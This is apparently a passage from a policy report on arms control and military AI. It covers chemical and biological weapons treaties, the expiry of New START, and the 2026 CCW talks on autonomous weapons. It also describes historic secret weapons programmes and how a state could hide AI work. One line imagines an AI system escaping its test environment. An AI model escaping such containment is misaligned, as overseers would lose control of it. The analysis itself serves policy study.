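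### Chemical and biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol banned only use, so states could keep large stocks in case an enemy broke it. Two later treaties also banned development, production and stockpiling. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lists banned chemicals in an annex and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. By 2022 states had destroyed 99% of their declared stocks under the inspectors' supervision, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023.

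States have seriously violated both treaties. The Soviet Union was building up a vast secret biological weapons programme when it signed the 1972 convention, and Syria used chemical weapons before and after it joined the 1993 one. Inspectors can count and destroy the stocks that a government declares, but they cannot make it declare everything. Fear of retaliation did not restrain the Syrian government either, because many of its victims were its own civilians, who had no gas masks and no chemical weapons to retaliate with.

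The Biological Weapons Convention has probably survived without inspectors because most governments have little use for biological weapons. The United States gave up its own before the treaty existed, having decided that they had limited military value. The treaty is therefore vulnerable if a government decides otherwise.

### Restraint without a treaty

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both showed that they could destroy satellites. Both cancelled their programmes in the 1980s, though they never signed an agreement not to deploy such weapons. Both relied on satellites to watch the other's missiles, so each had much to lose from a war in orbit. Cheating was also hard to hide, since a destructive test can scatter thousands of pieces of debris that stay in orbit for years.

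Several countries have since tested anti-satellite weapons, although none has deployed them widely. In 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles and invited other countries to do the same. Scharre and Lamberth think this restraint is at risk now that more than two states have the technology.

### Did states only give up what they did not want?

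Sceptics of arms control explain this record by arguing that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely states are to restrict it. The scholar M. W. Royse made this argument in 1928, pointing out that the Hague conference had kept high explosive shells, mines and torpedoes while banning "the perfectly useless free balloons". States have likewise kept nuclear weapons, even though they are far more horrible than gas.

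States tend to restrict weapons of little military value, which should lower expectations of restraint on AI, but they have also restricted weapons that were useful or prized. CNAS points out that gas still has military uses because the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. Blinding lasers had sellers and a Pentagon research programme, and the battleship was the most prized weapon of its day. A weapon's value also depends on whether the enemy will have it too. A state may value being the only one with gas and still prefer that nobody has it, as states do in the trust dilemma.

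A state may even support a ban because a weapon is powerful. Britain declined to ratify the 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but by 1907 it wanted the ban extended because aircraft had begun to threaten its lead at sea. France, Germany and Italy, which were making progress in the air, opposed the extension. A government may likewise support limits on AI because it thinks it is losing, and its rival will probably recognise that motive.

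Landmines are the hardest case for both sides of this argument. In 1995, only 14 states at a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons supported a ban on anti-personnel mines, which a person's presence or touch sets off. Because the convention requires consensus, Canada invited willing states to negotiate outside it, and 122 of them signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. States have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines, so the treaty changed what armies kept. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and many of the states that joined were at peace and expected to remain so.

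The sceptics are therefore mostly right about complete bans, but less convincing about limits on numbers. Rivals have accepted such limits on weapons they valued highly, though often for only a decade or two.

### Agreements now coming apart

Five NATO members left the Mine Ban Treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russian forces had laid at least seven types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine in the first months of the war. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawing from the treaty, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased. Finland announced the same intention two weeks later. The Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Ukraine declared in the summer of 2025 that it was suspending the treaty.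 In March 2025 Lithuania had also left the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives, and it too cited the threat from Russia.

The neighbour these states feared had never joined the agreement, so their restraint brought none in return. None of them accused another member of cheating.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026, the same month that Poland's membership of the mine treaty ended. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. According to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026), the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapons movements over the treaty's life, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023,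 which ended inspections and data exchanges, but said it would keep to the limits. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* reports a State Department estimate that Russia did not significantly exceed them. The limits thus remained in place for about three years after inspections ended.

Vladimir Putin had offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did too, but Donald Trump never formally replied. Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said that Russia was grossly violating it. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, also objected that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China had around 200 warheads in 2019 and may have about 1,000 by 2030. It refuses to join talks while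 its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and Russia wants Britain and France included if China is.

States have left such agreements before partly because of countries that were not bound by them. The United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, citing missiles from North Korea and Iran. It left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 because Russia had violated it, but both governments had also complained that the treaty did not bind China.

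It is uncertain whether the United States and Russia will replace New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). According to an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Such a statement does not limit how many weapons any of them can deploy. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warns in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* that each side may now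 add hundreds of warheads to its deployed forces for fear that the other is doing so.

### Why "weaponised AI" is too broad to ban

A ban on all military AI would lack the clear line that helped limit the use of gas. Armed forces use AI to predict when an engine will fail, sort satellite images and plan deliveries. These uses all make them better at fighting, but many resemble what an airline or a supermarket does. Experts also disagree about which software counts as AI. CNAS compares "no AI" to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". Under such a pledge, states would have had to decide whether a civilian railway could carry troops, or whether a factory could make both ploughs and shells.

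Between 1868 and 1938, states limited some particular products of industry. The leading military powers met more than 15 times in those years to discuss such limits, with mixed results. They could write rules for gas shells without restricting chemistry. Lena Trabucco of the University of Copenhagen draws a similar conclusion about AI weapons, which she calls "too diffuse to ban outright, too consequential to ignore".

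### Three narrower candidates

Autonomous weapons aimed at people, AI in nuclear launch decisions and the training of frontier AI (the most capable general models) would each need a different kind of agreement.

| What restraint needs | Autonomous weapons aimed at people | AI in nuclear launch decisions | Training of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value next to the harm | No, armies already find them useful | Probably, since the gain is small and an error could be catastrophic | Disputed, since both could be enormous |
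| A clear line | Clear in words, but hidden in software | Clear for the launch order, less so for the advice behind it | A limit on compute is clear but soon out of date |
| Few necessary parties | No | Yes, nine nuclear-armed states | Yes, for now |
| A way to see compliance | Very poor | Very poor | Better, since chips and data centres are physical |
| A penalty for a breach | Retaliation in kind, if the victim can tell | Weak, though a breach also endangers the violator | Rivals resume training, if there is time |

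Autonomous weapons aimed at people are the weakest candidates for a ban. Crootof combined her criteria with Watts's and found that only one, the strength of the public campaign, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons in general. Watts also thought that states were unlikely to accept specific rules soon. Both wrote before the war in Ukraine gave armies a strong reason to want such weapons. In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers, and argue that it has copied their strategy without adapting it to a different problem.

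That problem arises largely because autonomy is hard to see. A landmine is a recognisable object, but a drone that chooses its own targets may look the same as one with a pilot. Crootof found conflicting reports on whether a South Korean sentry gun, the SGR-A1, was autonomous. Even if inspectors could examine the software, a state could update it after they left. The weapon might also break the rule by accident, as the bombers over London did. For example, a drone allowed to attack only vehicles could mistake a group of people for a vehicle.

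Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could limit something visible instead, such as by banning all small armed drones, whether autonomous or not. Such a ban would be much easier to check, but states would be much less willing to accept it because their armies would also have to give up piloted drones.

An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions has the best prospects, although compliance is almost impossible to observe. The rule that only a human may order a launch is simple, and at most nine states need to agree to it. They would also give up little, because automation might save only a few minutes, while a false alarm could trigger a launch that leads to the destruction of the country relying on it. A government with good reasons of its own to keep the rule does not need much proof that its rival is keeping it too. However, a state might want automatic retaliation if it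 were afraid enough of losing its leaders in a surprise attack.

The rule would leave much uncovered. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces and use AI to organise and analyse the information. One of the plan's five lines of work is to integrate nuclear command and communications. A president could then give the order personally after seeing only what the software had selected.

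Frontier training is harder to judge because governments disagree about the stakes, and their expectations matter more here than any detail of the treaty. A government that expects training to bring a decisive strategic advantage would have more to gain by cheating than any government in the historical record, while one that expects to lose control of the system would have little to gain.

Training has one practical advantage over the other candidates. The largest models need thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and only a few countries control the supply of the chips and the machines that make them. States could limit the compute used in a single training run, much as the naval powers limited tonnage. But they would need to revise the limit often, because the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on a standard image recognition test halved every nine months from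 2012 to 2021, according to Lamberth and Scharre. At that rate, a result that needs the full permitted compute today would need a sixteenth of it in three years. A finished model also needs far less compute to run than to train, and a thief can copy it, so a limit on training does little about models that already exist.

States would also find it hard to agree on each one's share, because a state that is behind would prefer equal limits to the freeze at present levels that would suit a state that is ahead. Japan accepted a limit of three-fifths of the American battleship fleet for 14 years, but China has refused to discuss nuclear limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than America's.

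## Attempts to agree limits on military AI up to December 2026

No treaty yet limits autonomous weapons specifically. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the CCW, the convention that bans blinding lasers. In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording left open whether the resulting agreement would be legally binding.

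The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this "a monumental result" in presenting it to a preparatory committee the following week, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### What the experts agreed

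The elements include a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which the group had failed for years to agree on. The draft in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) defines such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged governments not to weaken or narrow the definition.

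According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said on the last day that he read the final version as covering weapons based on what they can do, regardless of what their makers designed them for. A drone that can hunt for targets on its own would therefore qualify even if its makers expected a pilot to fly it most of the time. The ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, depends on a weapon's purpose.

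In den Bosch also explained how specific a human instruction has to be for a weapon to fall outside the definition. A weapon may fall outside it if officers have picked out the particular enemy formation to attack, but falls inside if they send it to attack any tank it finds, because the weapon then selects which tank to hit.

The other elements affirm that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons. People must exercise control and judgement so that attacks stay within that law, and must understand what effects a weapon will have in the circumstances. States should reduce risks such as bias in the software, and people always remain responsible for an attack.

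Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating that the elements create no new obligations. In its view, "must" in the text refers to duties that each state already has, and human control does not mean constant direct control. The Red Cross complained that the text recalls general principles but gives weapon designers and commanders no operational guidance.

### What they removed

The United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that people review AI-selected targets, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

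Other delegations listed what had been removed from the text. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which would let investigators reconstruct why a weapon attacked a particular target. Norway regretted losing a rule that a person must authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland regretted losing legal reviews of modified weapons and any role for ethics. A prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons was also removed, although the Red Cross said it had been broadly supported throughout the talks.

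It is less clear who objected to each of these provisions. The United States gave a partial explanation, telling the committee that the group had run out of time to agree on when states should review modified weapons and on a more detailed account of how existing law applies.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The elements went to the convention's Review Conference, a five-day meeting in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations on binding rules. Most governments supported the proposal, but the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

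*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft wording changed through the final night of talks. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Supporters of a treaty first gave up a "framework protocol" for a "protocol", then accepted an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and finally one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 both had been removed. Diplomats in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation claimed that Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind.

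The change of verb probably matters less than the other losses. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, on Russia's initiative, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which it adopted in 2024. But that committee knew it was writing a treaty, while the experts on autonomous weapons have to recommend what legal status their text should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. They have not been instructed to include any prohibitions.

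The convention has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision. This gives a bargaining advantage to parties that can accept having no agreement. Russia could accept that outcome in Geneva, but the supporters of a treaty had spent three years on the text and wanted a result, so they made the concessions.

A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so Russia could have let others adopt one without joining. It probably had other reasons to object. A widely accepted ban can stigmatise a weapon even in countries that reject the ban, and it can become evidence of customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. India warned the preparatory committee against stigmatising new technologies, and Türkiye stated that it did not accept the elements as settled customary law.

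### What each side wants

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. It told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. It also said that discussing the subject outside the CCW would be counterproductive. Russia has a veto in the CCW, which helps explain this preference.

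The United States also resists binding rules but has been more willing to discuss the details. In September it proposed a mandate of several years, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian, diplomats accused the Russian delegates of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans looked for a compromise in November. Washington objects more broadly to international control of military AI as such. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution that set up three days of talks on the subject, because it feared a path towards global governance. It had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports.

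China says it supports the continuous development of rules through consensus, and The Guardian reports that it was among the states open to a protocol. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed to ban only weapons that have all five of these characteristics: they are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on these terms and still develop most of the weapons it is likely to build.

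Israel welcomed the September report but stressed that the report did not prejudge what form an agreement would take. In November, Israel, the United States and Russia opposed the push for binding rules, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaama Press. Israel has used AI to help select targets in Gaza, so a rule requiring people to review each target could affect weapons and procedures already in use.

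More surprisingly, the Guardian lists Ukraine among the states willing to accept a protocol, although Ukrainian forces already use autonomous drones. Ukraine may think that a protocol would permit most of those drones, or that it needs the goodwill of European governments that want one. But it suspended its obligations under the Mine Ban Treaty during the war, and might well do the same with a limit on drones.

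Supporters of a treaty say the technology is spreading faster than the law. Austria fears that national interpretations will differ, and New Zealand wants common obligations that will last. The group is large, but its members do not all agree. The Guardian reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea preferred a non-binding agreement in November. In September, however, France had said it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

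The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. It argues that a person who activates an autonomous weapon, unlike a soldier who fires a bullet, may not know what it will attack or when. The law requires that person to distinguish soldiers from civilians, which is hard to do without knowing the target or timing of the attack.

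### Going round the veto

Support for a treaty looks much stronger at the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 2 December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, 3 voted against and 15 abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). In the next vote, on 1 December 2025, 164 states voted in favour, 6 voted against and 7 abstained, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

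The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each resolution before the full Assembly does. In October 2026 it approved a new resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The committee's vote a year earlier was 156 in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions.

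These figures overstate how many states would join a strict treaty. A resolution does not bind those who vote for it, and the 2025 text referred only to "future negotiation". In Geneva, about 100 states favoured agreeing binding rules within a fairly short time. By August, only 66 of the convention's 128 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

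The Assembly could still start its own negotiations. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, but the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. Russia never signed that treaty, and the United States signed but never ratified it. The Assembly also started the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

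Willing states could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did over landmines and cluster munitions. Or they could stay within the CCW and use Article 8, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. Panama suggested exploring the Article 8 route in September. Governments would then have to agree on how the conference makes decisions, and the states that blocked the word "negotiate" would presumably insist on consensus again.

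Singapore made the main argument against all these routes when it told the preparatory committee that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building the weapons stayed out. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned that moving to another forum would deepen divisions. The landmine treaty is partial evidence against these objections, since it achieved a good deal without the great powers. However, an army that gives up landmines loses one defensive weapon, while one that gives up autonomous drones could be at a disadvantage in much of what it does against an enemy that has them.

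A treaty among willing states would probably attract mainly those that feel safe. It could still make components harder to buy or embarrass companies that make the weapons it covers, but it would do little to slow a race between the United States, China and Russia.

### Narrower commitments

Governments have also made several promises outside the CCW, all of them political and none legally binding.

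| Commitment | Who made it | What they promised | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing specified, and no means of checking |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | The United States and more than 50 other states, but not China or Russia | Legal reviews, testing, training and a way to switch off a system that misbehaves | Criticism at most |
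| Military AI summit declaration, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present, but not the United States or China | Shared principles for responsible military use | Criticism at most |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies, but not the United States or China | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents | No penalty |

The nuclear statement is the only one of the four that both leading AI powers have accepted. Reaching agreement was difficult because Beijing often suspects that American proposals to reduce risk are meant to hold China back. The statement does not cover software that advises leaders on whether to launch. Biden has since left office, and either government could abandon the promise without notice.

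A year later Mexico and others proposed a UN resolution on keeping nuclear weapon systems under human control. The First Committee adopted it by 115 votes to 8, with the United States voting against, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The resolution covered AI throughout nuclear command and communications. That broader scope may explain the American vote, since the Pentagon plans to bring AI into the networks that support a launch order.

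The political declaration places more demands on armed forces in their daily work, but its future is doubtful. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, a series of international summits could now take over the training and advice that Washington used to provide under the declaration. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* lists Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine among the signatories at the latest of these summits. Ukraine's signature is notable because the country is at war, but the principles do not require it to give up any weapon.

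The Paris Call concerns general AI more than weapons. Its signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and each signatory can decide for itself which tests are appropriate. An alert about an AI system that has escaped its test environment could still be useful to every government.

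### Which limits would change a weapons programme

Suppose an army is developing a drone that finds and attacks vehicles on its own. Under the elements of September 2026, the army must be able to use the drone lawfully, understand its effects and hold somebody responsible for them. Existing law already requires most of this, so the programme would continue. If the army's government had also endorsed the political declaration and took it seriously, engineers might spend extra months testing the drone and building a way to switch it off. That could prevent accidents, but it would not stop the army from acquiring the drone.

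The provisions that the experts removed would have been more restrictive. Engineers may need to retrain a drone's recognition software every few weeks as the enemy changes its camouflage. If each material change required a new legal review, some updates would arrive too late to be useful. A rule that a person must authorise changes to the drone's targets would prevent it from expanding its target list in flight, even when it had lost contact with its operator. A ban on unpredictable weapons might exclude software that continues to learn in the field. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would not affect this drone, but it would end any programme to build one that targets soldiers.

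If both governments kept to the nuclear statement, it would rule out a machine that launches missiles without an order, though neither has shown much interest in building one. The experts may try to restore the lost provisions on autonomous weapons before their mandate ends in 2028, but Russia and the United States can each block them again.

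## Secret weapons programmes and what an AI one would look like

A government that dislikes a limit on its weapons can sign the agreement and develop the weapon in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Other secret programmes, such as the United States' Manhattan Project, break no treaty. A weak state may hide its work because it expects rivals to attack before the weapon is ready, and a state that is ahead may hide its work to keep its lead.

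Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that a state which reveals enough to prove its compliance may also show a rival where its forces are weak. Even a compliant state can therefore have reason to keep secrets, which makes secrecy poor evidence of cheating, although a rival may have little other evidence.

### Hiding a place or hiding a purpose

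A state can hide a facility's existence or only its purpose. Americans did both with whisky during Prohibition. Some distilled it in the woods, and some pharmacists sold it as medicine to customers who were not ill. Police had to search the woods to catch the distillers, but they already knew where the pharmacies were and had to find out whether the customers were really ill.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction for data centres. Satellite images can help find a data centre that a state has not declared, but they are much less useful if the building is well known and its owner lies about the work inside. For example, an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations would deserve some suspicion.

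### German pilots in Russia

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and barred it from having aircraft, armoured vehicles and submarines. Germany and Soviet Russia restored relations in April 1922, and their armies soon began planning a secret partnership. The Germans wanted somewhere to train and test weapons far from Allied inspectors, and the Soviets wanted German technology.

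The result, as the historian Ian Johnson describes in War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*, was four secret bases that the two armies ran in the Soviet Union. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived at the flying school in Lipetsk over the years. Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. tested tank designs at Kazan, and the other two bases worked on chemical weapons. The German army paid for part of this from "black funds" that it hid from its own government.

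The secret came out because the aircraft company Junkers had run up heavy losses on a factory near Moscow, and its owner leaked details to members of the German parliament. The Manchester Guardian published the story on 3 December 1926. The Weimar Republic's *December 1926* records that the politician Philipp Scheidemann denounced the army's leaders in parliament two weeks later, and the government lost a vote of no confidence.

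Lipetsk grew rapidly in 1927, even though Allied inspectors had reported that January that Germany had never disarmed and never intended to. In the Nanovic Institute's *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson*, Johnson says he was surprised by how much people knew at the time and how little anybody did about it. Britain was fairly sympathetic to Germany, and France could not act alone. Another scandal two years later revealed that Germany was building submarines and aircraft, and the Allies again did nothing. The bases closed in 1933, when Hitler no longer saw a need to hide German rearmament.

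The University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance* states that Hitler could not have built his air and tank forces in six years without this partnership. That may overstate the partnership's role, since Germany also needed the money and factories that Hitler committed to rearmament after 1933. But the programme saved years of design and training, at low cost because it built prototypes instead of whole fleets. It also led Western leaders to underestimate German technology in the crises of the late 1930s.

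### Soviet biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to establish a large one, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and a year later it created an organisation called Biopreparat as a cover for the weapons work.

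The microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik directed one of Biopreparat's institutes. His laboratory officially developed vaccines and ways of protecting crops, but his real task was to design equipment and production methods for weapons, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). Most of the programme's buildings would have looked normal in a country with a large pharmaceutical industry. Some estimates put the whole programme at 47 or more laboratories and test sites with over 40,000 workers, including 9,000 scientists, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

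Outsiders had an early warning in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military compound in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that workers there had complained of clogged filters and neglected maintenance. Senior officers learned of the accident, but nobody told the city's officials or even the Ministry of Defence in Moscow. The authorities later blamed contaminated meat and killed more than 100 stray dogs and other animals. They also barred independent scientists from investigating, so foreign experts argued for years about whether the outbreak was natural. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth thirteen years after the accident.

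Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. The Soviet Union had concealed its scale for 17 years after signing the treaty, even from governments that suspected it of cheating. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992 and gave more details. Some of the programme may still be secret. *Nuclear blindness* notes that Western experts had been unable to visit the programme's military facilities, and *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes two historians of the programme who could not rule out that Russia had kept some of it.

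### Iraq's nuclear programme

After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981, Iraq started a secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. The attack had given it a strong reason to hide the work from the air. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so international inspectors regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, but they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site, while the government built secret plants elsewhere.

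Iraq's nuclear weapons programme employed thousands of people and lasted about ten years. Foreign intelligence agencies knew that Iraq wanted a bomb but missed most of the work, partly because Iraq relied heavily on an enrichment method from the 1940s. The United States had abandoned the method as wasteful, and few analysts expected anyone to revive it.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme came to light only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. When the bombing began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list. After the war, inspectors eventually found more than 20. Iraq denied that it had enriched uranium until a defector described the equipment. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying some of the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The government admitted to the programme the following month.

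### Racing against a programme that is not there

States have also made the opposite mistake. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. German officials concluded in 1942 that they could not have one ready in time to affect the war, and their project stayed small. The Americans did not know this. By the time the Manhattan Project reached its peak, it employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

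In November 1944, American scientists following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of that year because its original purpose, to build a bomb before Germany did, no longer applied. Almost everyone else stayed, and by the time the United States used the bomb against Japan, the project had factories, a budget and a second enemy to justify it.

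In the 1950s, Americans overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had, a mistake that became known as the missile gap. The Soviet Union was actually behind, and Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting, hoping to hide his weakness. The country was closed to most foreigners, and American spy planes had photographed only part of it, so analysts could not rule out missile bases in the rest. Satellites began photographing the rest in August 1960, but by the time they had settled the question, the United States was already building up its own force, and Khrushchev's bluff had left his country much further behind.

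### How secrecy causes both mistakes

Analysts who can see only a small part of a programme have to fill in the rest from what they already expect. After Sverdlovsk, whether people blamed bad meat or a weapons laboratory could depend on how much they trusted the Soviet government. Secrecy also makes it hard to learn much from a search that finds nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival has a secret programme, and its spies would have a 20% chance of finding it within a year if one exists. If they find nothing in that year, the government should still put the chance at about 44%. If they would have had a 90% chance of finding it, the figure falls to about 9%.

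One state's mistake can also lead to another's. The Soviet leadership seems to have wrongly believed that the United States had never ended its biological weapons programme, and American disinformation may have strengthened that belief. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this spurred the Soviet programme. Western intelligence then underestimated that programme.

Iraq shows how a government that has missed a secret weapons programme can later believe in one that no longer exists. American and British officials knew they had missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and were determined not to do so again. Iraq had since abandoned the programme and destroyed its banned weapons, but it had carried out much of the destruction in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove that the weapons were gone. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003 and found no active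 nuclear programme.

### What an AI programme might hide

A state could run a secret AI programme without a hidden base, by changing the software in weapons it already has. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones that can find targets by themselves but wait for an operator to approve each attack. Engineers could remove the approval step with a software update. If a treaty required human approval, the army's breakout time, the time between breaking an agreement and having a usable capability, might be a matter of hours.

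The army would still want to test whether its drones could tell enemy vehicles from its own, and a rival might notice the trials. But it could learn a lot from ordinary flights with an operator in charge. A harmless change can also raise suspicion. Lamberth and Scharre consider devices that would alert inspectors whenever a weapon's software changed, but warn that a routine improvement just before a conflict could make other states assume a violation.

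Military work is even easier to hide in a civilian data centre, because the chips that train a customer service chatbot can also train a system that plans air strikes or breaks into foreign networks. Biopreparat had to present itself as a vaccine maker while it worked on plague in its laboratories. An AI company might not need a pretence, because it could sell the same model to hospitals and to the army. A government could then keep the military use secret while publicising everything else about the data centre.

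A laboratory could also find an offensive capability by accident. A company might train a model to be good at mathematics or programming, then discover while testing it before release that it can do something dangerous. Nobody would have set out to make a weapon, so a rival's spies would have had no weapons programme to find before then.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards meant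 to resist quantum computers.

According to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), AI companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that they could plausibly break some encryption with enough compute. This had been kept secret since the summer. The government asked the companies to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused, and AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) takes their statement as a sign that they are still running tests.

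Britain also learned of the discovery before the public knew who had made it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency heard about it from the Americans through classified channels. The agency's chief technology officer called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms.

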